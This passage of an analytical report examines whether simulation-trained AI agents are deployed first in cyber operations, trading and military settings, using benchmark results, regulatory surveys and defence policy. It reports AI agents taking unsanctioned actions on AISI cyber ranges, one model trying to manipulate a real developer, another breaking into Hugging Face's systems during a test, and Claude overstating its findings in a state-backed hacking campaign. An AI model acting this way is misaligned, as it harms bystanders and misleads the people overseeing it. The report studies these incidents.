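GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they devised experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026, describing the technical report).

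The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is therefore not typical. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

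AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80% rather than METR's 50%. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, about half the doubling time it had estimated the previous November. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. AISI says its estimates understate what the best models can do, and the low token limit is one likely reason.

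### What a range leaves out

Security software on Zero Energy's machines could respond automatically, but no person or AI agent was watching for intruders. A typical run took 15.4 hours, so a competent security team would have had that long to notice something. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows protection that didn't work properly on the range. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

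Other differences make the range harder than many real networks. It was small and tidy, without the forgotten machines and old software that most companies accumulate, and it had no employees for an attacker to deceive. Zorz also notes that larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. Zero Energy therefore can't show how often the same models would succeed against a real company, though it does show that they can find their own way through a network that specialists tried to secure. AISI's ranges are quickly becoming more realistic. Earlier in 2026, AISI listed defensive software among the things its ranges lacked, and Zero Energy has some.

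Closed ranges also lack bystanders. Every machine the agent can reach is part of the exercise, so it loses nothing by trying them all. On the internet, most reachable machines belong to people who have nothing to do with the task. Entering those machines without permission is a crime in most countries, and professional testers work under contracts that list the systems in scope. An agent that has practised only on ranges may never have had a reason to respect such limits.

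In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, when it found that some agents had acted outside their task. It later published an incident report. iTnews reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer. The same month, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems when it was supposed to be taking a test.

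### Campaigns against real targets

Some operators don't care about permission. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. Irregular calls it the first publicly documented case in which a state-backed group used a leading AI model as its main operator rather than just an assistant.

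Checking Claude's overstated reports slowed the campaign, and Irregular considers the need for such checks one of the practical barriers to fully autonomous attacks. An automatic check, like the flag an agent captures on a practice range, would remove the barrier. Real targets don't contain flags, so the score that makes practice on a range so efficient is partly missing in the field.

A more autonomous campaign may have followed. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. This is much weaker evidence than the 2025 case, because the report gives few details and Booz Allen sells cyber services and argues for more spending on them.

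### Defensive use

Defenders have begun to use general-model agents as well, but more cautiously. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their own research platform, and fixed several real problems. A staging copy runs the same software as the live system, but no users depend on it, so a mistake by an agent would have done little harm.

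Many organisations routinely let security software quarantine a file or disconnect a computer without human approval, which is the fourth stage of the deployment ladder. This software mostly follows written rules or uses classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful software. Like missile defences, it is therefore evidence that operators are willing to let systems act on their own, but not that training in simulation is valuable.

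Attackers also find it easier to tolerate mistakes. At the median price, ten attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $1,700, and an intruder needs only one of them to succeed. A defensive agent that makes the wrong decision once in ten times would soon be switched off. Attackers can therefore use an agent at a level of reliability that no hospital or bank would accept from a defender. The systems described here are at these stages:

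| System | Main source of its skill | Stage | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies of Saika and colleagues | Abstract simulator | 1 | Nothing during an episode |
| Defenders of Nyberg and colleagues | Abstract simulator | 1 | Nothing during an episode |
| FOE-Dreamer | Emulated network and world model | 1 | Nothing during an episode |
| AI Cyber Challenge finalists | General models and testing tools | 1, though some flaws were real | Built the systems; reported the real flaws |
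| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | General model | 1 | Set the goal |
| AISI's search of its own platform | General models | 2 | Ran the search and fixed the problems |
| Campaign disclosed in November 2025 | General model | 3, with many steps at 4 | Chose targets and checked findings |
| Automatic malware blocking | Rules and labelled examples | 4 | Set the policy in advance |

The systems trained in network simulators are all at the first stage. AI agents did reach real use early in cyber operations, as the argument predicts, but they weren't trained in the way it describes. A general model may have been trained through practice on copies of real software, which would count as simulation in a broad sense. Developers rarely publish how much of this practice a model had, so outsiders can't easily separate its effect from that of training on text.

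### Removing attack material from training

If breaking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, developers can't easily remove one skill from a model without damaging the other. A developer could test this by training a model without texts and exercises about cyberattacks and measuring how much lower it scored on a hacking test.

A small drop would suggest that a model can become good at attacking networks without much practice at it, which would make cheap cyber simulation look less necessary than the argument assumes. If the drop were large, the skill would seem to depend on attack-specific training, but the result wouldn't show whether the texts or the exercises mattered more.

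Leaving the material out would offer less protection if the developer also released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with enough computing power could then train the model on that material. Governments already test individual models for this kind of skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, includes a test of whether the model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. In 2025 AISI found that models with public weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and it has since found a smaller gap. If the gap stays that small, attackers could have a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2027, and no company could switch it off.

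## Trading

Profit is a poor guide for training trading agents, even though a firm can measure it every day and it looks like a clearer score than anything in air combat or cyber operations. Luck can hide skill for years, recorded prices don't react to an agent's orders, and other traders adapt to whatever beats them. The best-documented learning agents in real markets try to get a good price for trades a customer has already chosen, which is a more modest job than seeking profit.

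### How luck looks like skill

Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 10% a year, with a volatility of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. Developers usually estimate the ratio with a backtest, which runs the strategy on past prices and adds up what it would have earned.

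A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but in a one-year backtest its measured ratio varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. Anyone who tests many worthless strategies and keeps the best will therefore find one that looks good. Bailey and López de Prado published a correction for this in 2014, and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets out the formula. The best of N independent strategies without skill will have an average measured ratio of about

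$$SR_0 = s\left[(1-\gamma_E)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma_E\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here s is the standard deviation of a measured ratio, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, γ_E is Euler's constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. For 1,000 strategies and one year of data, this gives

$$SR_0 \approx 0.423 \times 3.09 + 0.577 \times 3.38 \approx 3.26$$

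*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded 545 trials but had only 139 days of test data. With that many trials on so little data, the best daily Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone was 0.26, or more than 4 annualized. Very few professional funds sustain a ratio that high, and none of the paper's portfolios came close to it.

Backtest overfitting means choosing a strategy because it happened to suit past data. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) defines it as occurring when the strategy that ranks best on past data can be expected to rank below average on new data.

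Reinforcement learning makes overfitting harder to control, because every adjustment to the policy is in effect another trial on the same data. A training run may make millions of adjustments, and they aren't independent, so nobody knows what number of trials, N, to use in the formula. A faster simulator doesn't help either, because replaying last year's prices adds no new evidence, whereas a dogfight simulator can generate a new fight every time.

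Collecting more evidence is slow. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that it takes 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is better than chance. The time needed falls with the square of the ratio, so a strategy with a ratio of 2 would need less than three years. But a market rarely stays the same for decades. In *Exploring data with AI* (2018), López de Prado told the futures industry association FIA that most researchers fit their models to a historical scenario that won't happen again.

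*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that different backtesting programs can give materially different Sharpe ratios for the same strategy on the same data, and that correcting for the number of trials doesn't fix this.

### Recorded prices do not react

A large order to buy pushes the price up, and a large order to sell pushes it down. This effect is called market impact. On average, it follows a square-root rule:

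$$\frac{\Delta p}{p} = Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

The left-hand side is the relative change in price, σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the volume traded in a day, and Y is a constant close to 1. If Y is 1 and daily volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. An order four times as large moves it only twice as far, by 0.4%.

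The rule has unusually strong support for a law about human behaviour. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) examined all trading accounts and all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. A square root is a power of 0.5. The average power measured was 0.489, which is the figure the study's method would give if the true power were exactly 0.5. The average value of Y across stocks was 0.84, which would make the move in the example 0.17%. Earlier research was less consistent. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites a power of about 0.5 for Madrid but 0.7 for London.

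An agent trained on recorded prices never pays this cost. If it finds a pattern that earns 0.1% per trade, doubling the order in a replay doubles the profit, so training pushes the agent towards the largest order it can place. In a real market with the example's figures, an order for 1% of daily volume pushes the price up by 0.2%. If the price follows the square-root curve as the order fills, the agent pays on average two-thirds of that, or 0.13%, above the recorded price, so the trade loses money. The most profitable order would be about 0.25% of daily volume, and any order above about 0.56% would make a loss, even ignoring fees and the cost of selling again.

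Developers can add the square-root rule to a replay, much as Swift's engineers added measured errors to their drone simulator. But the rule describes an average over many orders, and a single order's impact can differ greatly from that average. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, calls market impact "notoriously hard to model", especially for thinly traded securities, according to The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*.

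### Rivals change their behaviour

The fund manager Ernest Chan told FIA that markets differ from chess and Go because a trader who has lost to someone will behave differently in the next trade. Vaslav Glukhov, who led quantitative research on electronic trading in Europe for JPMorgan, similarly called markets "Darwinian". These are practitioners' impressions rather than measurements, but rivals could plausibly adapt.

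An exchange publishes a live order book, which lists the current offers to buy and sell at each price. Other firms can therefore observe traces of an agent's behaviour all day, whereas KataGo's adversaries needed a copy of the program to practise against. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes how a learning algorithm could recognise a large investor's steady buying, buy first, and make the investor pay more.

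Many trading firms predict prices from similar features of the order book, such as the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* warns that a rival could work out how these features affect other firms' predictions and place orders that steer them. A backtest, which replays recorded market data, wouldn't reveal this weakness because the traders in the recording weren't trying to fool the agent being tested.

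### Three kinds of market simulator

The simplest market simulator replays recorded orders and prices. An agent can learn from it how order books usually behave and when small orders tend to get good prices. The replay omits the agent's own effect on prices, but this hardly matters if the orders are small enough. With 2% daily volatility, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume moves the price by only about 0.02%. But because a replay can't show how anyone would have responded to the agent, it is poorly suited to training agents to handle large orders or compete with particular rivals.

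A second kind of simulator fills the market with artificial traders. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes one in which tens of thousands of them send messages to a simulated exchange, with an adjustable delay between each trader and the exchange. If the agent places a large order, the artificial traders see it and respond, so the agent can learn that its orders affect how others trade. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021) connects this simulator to standard reinforcement learning software. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025) uses graphics processors to train many high-frequency trading agents together, so an agent's rivals can learn too.

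The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide how the artificial traders behave or what they try to achieve. If those traders always buy after a price fall, an agent can learn to profit from a habit that real traders don't have. Letting the artificial traders learn removes some hand-written habits but brings back the problem of self-play, in which agents get used to opponents that their own training produced.

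The third kind learns to imitate a market from its records. In *MarketGPT*, Wheeler and Varner (2024) train a model similar to a language model to produce orders for a simulated exchange. Microsoft's MarS also simulates markets by generating one order at a time. *M3* (2026) describes a model that predicts the next order from earlier orders and the state of the order book. A separate program matches buyers with sellers, updates the book, and returns it to the model for the next prediction. M3 can repeat this process from the same starting point to generate many possible futures, including ones in which a large order arrives or most offers disappear.

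This gives an agent more variety than a replay and more realistic behaviour than hand-written traders. However, a model that generates realistic orders may not react realistically to the agent's own trades. *A Data-driven Market Simulator for Small Data Environments* (2020) warns that the usual indicators of realism may not be enough to judge a generative model. In recorded data, prices may rise after a big purchase partly because the buyer had information that other traders lacked. A model trained on those records could teach an agent to expect the same rise when it buys without any such information.

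That error would matter less if trading itself causes most of the impact, whatever the buyer knows. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence for this mechanical cause, including the finding that the square-root rule also holds for the small orders into which traders split a large one. Reproducing the rule is therefore one useful test of a learned market. Passing it would not show how the market would behave in a crisis unlike any in its training data, or how rivals would adapt to a new agent over several months.

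### Agents that fill orders

Order execution avoids some of these problems. A pension fund that wants to buy a million shares usually gives the job to a broker, whose software splits the order into smaller ones. Buying too quickly pushes up the price, but the price may also rise for other reasons while the software waits.

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) uses a reinforcement learning agent called Aiden for this task. According to RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research group, Aiden receives several hundred numbers at each step about the order book, its own recent actions and the shares it still has to buy. It then chooses how aggressively to trade, from doing nothing or cancelling its orders to buying immediately at the sellers' asking price. Another program turns that choice into an order.

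Aiden's reward depends on the difference between the price it obtains and the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of all trades in the period, weighted by size. If the market's VWAP is $100.00 and Aiden pays an average of $99.98, it beats the benchmark by 0.02%. This removes much of the luck from the score, because a general rise in the market raises the benchmark as well as Aiden's costs.

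Execution also produces evidence faster than investing. Suppose a new agent saves 0.01% per order, while luck changes each result by about 0.5%. It takes about 27,000 orders to be 99.9% confident that the saving is real. A broker that fills 1,000 orders a day would fill that many in less than six weeks, compared with the 43 years for the investment strategy.

The benchmark is flawed because it includes the agent's own trades. An agent that did all of the day's buying would match it exactly, however far it had pushed up the price. Comparing the agent's price with the price when the order arrived avoids this problem but makes the score depend more on random market movements. RBC launched a second agent, Aiden Arrival, in 2022, and *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* describes an arrival-price version among RBC's products for shares.

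Aiden closely fits the definition of a simulation-trained agent. It learned in a market simulated from historical data, faster than real time and without risking money, and RBC Borealis says that training several competing agents in the same market can speed up learning. It is also used routinely on customers' orders. The customer approves the overall order, but Aiden chooses the individual trades, which puts it at the fourth stage of the deployment ladder for that task. RBC's description includes no figures for how much money Aiden saves.

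The fourth stage was a smaller step than it sounds because brokers already used hand-written programs to split orders. The learned policy therefore replaced a set of rules, not a person who approved each trade. Somebody else still decides whether a share is worth buying, and Aiden decides how to buy it. Saab's trials divided the work similarly, with the agent manoeuvring and the pilot deciding whether to fire.

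### JPMorgan's two systems

JPMorgan started earlier, using a learning system called LOXM for European share orders in 2017 and, according to FIA, extending it worldwide at the end of that year. LOXM chose the size and price of an order and how long to leave it open. According to Glukhov, quoted in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018), the bank trained it by simulating orders, the resulting trades and their effect on the market, which a plain replay of past trading leaves out.

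Glukhov also said that the bank had to be able to show that LOXM wouldn't disrupt markets and to explain it to clients and regulators with more than "that's what the machine tells us".

Another JPMorgan system shows how this requirement can limit deployment. In 2019 the bank introduced DNA, short for "deep neural network for algo execution", for currency orders. Markets Media reports that DNA used reinforcement learning and simulated data from different market conditions to assess ways of placing orders. According to *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, the bank later phased it out because of its complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that were easier to explain to clients. The withdrawal suggests that a trading agent that scores well may still be dropped if its operator can't explain its trades.

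### Hedging and market making

A bank that has sold an option on shares, which is the right to buy or sell them at a fixed price, can hedge by trading the shares to offset its losses on the option. Hedging suits simulation because a computer can generate as many price paths as the developers want and calculate the loss on each. *A Data-driven Market Simulator for Small Data Environments* reports that an earlier neural network hedged convincingly on paths from standard mathematical models. But the network learns the assumptions of whichever model produced the paths, so more practice makes it better at hedging in that model's market but not necessarily in the real one.

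Market makers continually offer to buy and sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. AFM reports that they use self-learning models to forecast price movements and incoming orders. A firm can use such a forecast without letting a learned policy choose its trades, so the use of AI in market making doesn't by itself show that market makers use simulation-trained agents.

### Most trading AI only forecasts

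Machine learning is common in high-frequency trading, but reinforcement learning is not. In 2022 the AFM surveyed a sample of Dutch high-frequency trading firms and found that 80–100% of their algorithms for shares and futures used machine learning. Almost all of these models were trained on past examples to predict a price. The firms' programmers wrote the rules for turning predictions into orders, such as "buy if the model expects the price to rise in the next second". The AFM found no firm in the sample using reinforcement learning, though most thought it might become promising. In 2024 Bagattini, an economist at ESMA, still described self-updating methods such as reinforcement learning as "rare in practice" in securities markets.

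By April 2026 the AFM had described self-learning models that adjust the pace of large orders. It also reported that fast trading firms were starting to compete more on the quality of their models and their computing power than on speed. This weakens the objection that neural networks are too slow for trading, at least for firms that don't need the fastest response.

ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which firms listed 836 uses of AI, about half of them still in development. Only 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading, compared with 86 customer chatbots. Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous. These figures understate the importance of AI in trading, because a single trading algorithm may handle a large share of a market's orders. The sample also contained many small firms, and only eight respondents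 came from the Netherlands, where the AFM had found heavy use of machine learning.

### Language models with real money

Central bankers expect general-model agents to do more than fill orders. In a 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the financial system was likely to move quickly towards having AI agents devise and carry out trading strategies, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. Breeden also thought that relying on a person to approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. This was a forecast, and in April 2026 the AFM found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and that people usually still set the approvals and controls.

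Private investors may move faster than banks, since they have no clients to satisfy. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI to write trading programs and handing their portfolios to agents. This supports the premise that somebody will accept the risk, but it is little evidence of whether the agents trade well.

Brian Kelly trades his own money through Bracket22, a firm with one human and four AI agents. One agent tests strategies, another studies price charts, a third challenges the investment case, and the fourth coordinates the others. Kelly makes the final decisions, which puts Bracket22 at the third stage of the ladder. He estimates that the agents cost $30,000–40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for the staff and offices of an earlier fund. Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*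 notes that Kelly has disclosed no returns, so his estimated savings are the only available measure of success.

Agents that are cheap to run can make it harder to find a good trading strategy, because they can run more tests, and each extra test is another chance for a worthless strategy to look good by luck. If an agent tested 10,000 worthless strategies instead of 1,000 on a year of data, the highest Sharpe ratio expected by chance would rise from 3.26 to 3.86.

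A language model may also have read about the events in the backtest. If it learned that a company collapsed in 2023, it can avoid that company's shares in a replay of 2023 without any skill at forecasting. The developers can limit the test to data from after its training ended, but for a new model that may be only a few months of data. With six months of data, the best of 1,000 worthless strategies would have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.6.

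## Whether these domains reach deployment first

Even a skilled agent does no useful work until someone with access to the real system decides to use it. JPMorgan's LOXM was placing real share orders in 2017, three years before a simulation-trained agent beat a fighter pilot in a simulator. As of December 2026, no air force has announced routine use of such an agent.

### The operator's decision

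A simple model shows what goes into the decision. An operator gains by deploying an agent if

$$B + qL > p\,s\,H$$

B is the direct benefit, such as lower costs or faster reactions. L is what the operator loses if a rival deploys a similar agent and the operator does not, and q is the probability that the rival deploys one. p is the probability of a serious failure, H is the total harm the failure would do, and s is the share of that harm the operator would bear.

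Suppose B is 10, L is 20, p is 0.1 and H is 500. An operator that bore all the harm would expect to lose 50 and gain at most 30 by deploying its agent, so it would wait. If other people bear 70% of the harm, the operator's expected loss falls to 15, and it deploys whenever it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to deploy. Two such operators may both wait if each trusts the other to wait, or both deploy if neither does, even though their agents are equally dangerous in both cases.

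The early domains differ in who bears the harm. A broker pays for its agent's bad trades in compensation and lost customers, at least until the damage spreads to the wider market. A criminal who runs a hacking agent bears almost none of the harm. An air force is somewhere in between, because a faulty combat agent could kill its own side's pilots as well as civilians. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid change in weapons policy could put American troops, allies and partners at risk.

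Speed adds to B when waiting for a person would make the agent's action useless, as in missile defence or fast trading. Speed matters less in network intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took 15.4 hours, so an attacker gains mainly cheap labour. On the battlefield, the problem is often the radio link. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most drones need a continuous link to an operator and become useless when jamming or terrain cuts it. A small attack drone in Ukraine also takes three to six people to operate. An army could therefore want autonomy even where a person would have time to decide.

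### A policy of moving fast

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made an unusually blunt case for speed in its January AI strategy. Hegseth calls military AI a race and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the model, this means that B + qL exceeds psH, but the strategy includes no estimate of either side. It also doesn't define "alignment". The sentence comes from a passage about how quickly the department adopts AI, so Hegseth may have meant agreement among offices rather than AI systems that pursue the intended goals. Under either reading, he is telling the department to go ahead before everyone's doubts are settled.

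The strategy orders the department's chief AI office to measure how quickly the leading projects deploy their systems and to report the results every month, but it doesn't order a similar count of failures. A Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that don't come from a statute, and Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification.

Of the strategy's seven leading projects, Ender's Foundry is the most relevant to the argument about simulation. It is meant to improve military simulation and shorten the loop between simulation, development and operations. The strategy's one-sentence description of the project doesn't mention training agents, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon expects simulation-trained agents to be deployed first.

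Much of the strategy is about general models. One project develops agents to help manage battles, another gives three million staff access to commercial models, and a third builds agents for office work. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Agents based on these models would get much of their skill from the training done by commercial developers, not from military simulation.

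The case for urgency depends on what rivals have already done. According to CSIS, nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. But the same analysis later urges the United States to start experimenting because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The difference matters because an operator that overestimates q deploys too early, which gives its rival a real reason to hurry.

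The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, 240 times the $225 million the group started with in late 2025. The department also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The officials in charge say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The command will focus on cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, many of which may contain nothing trained in a simulator.

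### Who can stop a deployment

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The main rules, in the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

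The directive's testing standard would be hard for a simulation-trained agent to meet. A weapon has to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and no published flight trial has shown that an agent can do this. A new version also needs a new review if its algorithms differ enough to fall outside the original approval. An air force that retrained its agent every week, as Helsing did with Centaur, would have to decide each time whether the new version needed another review.

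But the directive's rules are loosest where competition and time pressure are strongest. They don't cover cyber operations, and they exempt supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, provided the systems target objects such as incoming missiles and not people. Officials can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

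Policy limits on autonomy may also be easy to relax. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Moving those weapons to the fourth stage of the deployment ladder would require a policy decision but no new software.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. Some of the 2023 rules may no longer apply. A Senate committee tried to make the review process law in its draft of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would require a way for operators to intervene or stop a weapon, and records of how the weapon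 selected targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

Enforcing rules takes staff and money, and both are short. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang.

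Ordinary bureaucracy may delay deployment more than any rule about autonomy, and it delays good and bad systems alike. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, compared with Hegseth's target of 30 days for new models. One service's tests are not formally recognised by another, so the same model may have to pass twice.

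### Suppliers and rivals as brakes

AI companies can refuse to let the military use their models in certain ways. Hegseth's strategy aims to end such refusals by writing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets this wording as replacing a special, higher standard of human control with the legal standard for force in general. The strategy doesn't explicitly withdraw the older standard, so commanders may disagree about which one applies.

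Anthropic tested this form of veto in early 2026 by rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure no company could disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on and, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy.

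A supplier can still decline to sell, but this only slows deployment if its competitors decline too. Refusal also has less effect on narrow policies, because an air force or its contractor can train a dogfighting agent in its own simulator without an AI company's permission.

Rivals could agree to restrain themselves, which would lower q for both. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even a signed agreement would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for approval looks the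 same from outside as one that doesn't. For the weapons Tan describes, even inspecting the hardware might not reveal the difference.

### How markets manage without approval

Market regulators let machines trade without human approval but limit the damage a single order can do. Under the US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, brokers must automatically check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. European rules that took effect in 2018 add limits on prices, order sizes and the number of messages, and require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

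These checks take a tiny fraction of a second and don't require anyone to understand why the agent chose the order. They lower H, the harm from a failure, which makes it easier for an operator to accept the fourth stage. They can still miss many small orders that each stay within the limits but together do damage.

A combat agent could have similar limits. The Pentagon's directive already requires autonomous weapons to stay within a set time and area, and to stop or ask for instructions if they can't. But an agent that stays within its area could still mistake an airliner there for a military aircraft.

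### Cases outside the three domains

Judging whether these domains reach deployment first requires comparing them with work that involves no enemy. One of the clearest examples is Loon, a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons couldn't steer, but they could rise or sink to find a wind blowing in the right direction. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that practised this in simulated winds. It then controlled real balloons in several parts of the world, including a 39-day test over the Pacific, and did better than Loon's previous control program. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021 for commercial reasons.

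Walking robots followed a similar path. In 2020 researchers at ETH Zurich trained a policy entirely in simulation, and it kept a four-legged robot on its feet in mud, snow and rubble. By 2024 Boston Dynamics had added a simulation-trained policy to the software that controls how Spot, its commercial four-legged robot, walks. A robot that falls may be damaged, but it can usually get up and keep walking.

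Driving is a mixed case. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, and no human approves each turn. The company relies heavily on simulation, but its systems also learn from recordings of human driving. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported a policy that had learned to drive purely by self-play, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, but they tested it only in simulation. The evidence so far is that simulation helped driverless cars reach the fourth stage, not that practice in simulation was enough.

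Coding agents learn partly from scored exercises and can practice on a copy of the software. They edit files and run programs, and users can often set whether to approve each step. Many of these agents are therefore at the third or fourth stage depending on that setting, as Centaur might be if Saab changed its rules.

Chatbots are the hardest case to reconcile with the predicted order. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. People ask chatbots for help with homework, health, relationships and much else that is difficult to score, and no person approves each reply. When someone asks whether to change jobs, the chatbot only advises, and the user's decision could serve as an approval step. But a person who wants comfort or an explanation has already received the service when the reply appears, so a later decision can't serve that purpose.

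A medical pilot shows how an operator can deliberately give an AI more autonomy in stages. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

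Utah's pilot program is due to pass from the third stage to the fourth after only 100 patients, while air combat agents have spent four years in supervised flight trials. A hundred patients are too few to reveal rare harms. If a serious mistake happened once in 500 prescriptions, the physician would have an 82% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Limiting the program to a short list of mild treatments probably protects patients more than the 100-patient threshold does.

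| Task | First real use or trial | Learned mainly in simulation? | Highest stage by December 2026 | Adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling share orders (LOXM) | 2017 | Yes | 4 | Other traders |
| Balloon navigation (Loon) | By 2020 | Yes | 4, until 2021 | None |
| Public driverless taxis (Waymo) | 2020 | Partly | 4 | None |
| Chatbot replies (ChatGPT) | 2022 | No | 4 | None |
| Air-combat manoeuvre | 2022 | Yes | 2 | Enemy pilots |
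| Walking (Spot) | By 2024 | Partly | 4 | None |
| Coding agents | By 2025 | Partly, on scored exercises | 3 or 4 | None |
| Network intrusion by a general model | 2025 | Unclear | 3, with many steps at 4 | Defenders |
| Network defence by a narrow policy | None published | Yes | 1 | Attackers |
| Acne prescribing in Utah | 2026 | Unclear | 3, with 4 planned | None |

### Three versions of the claim

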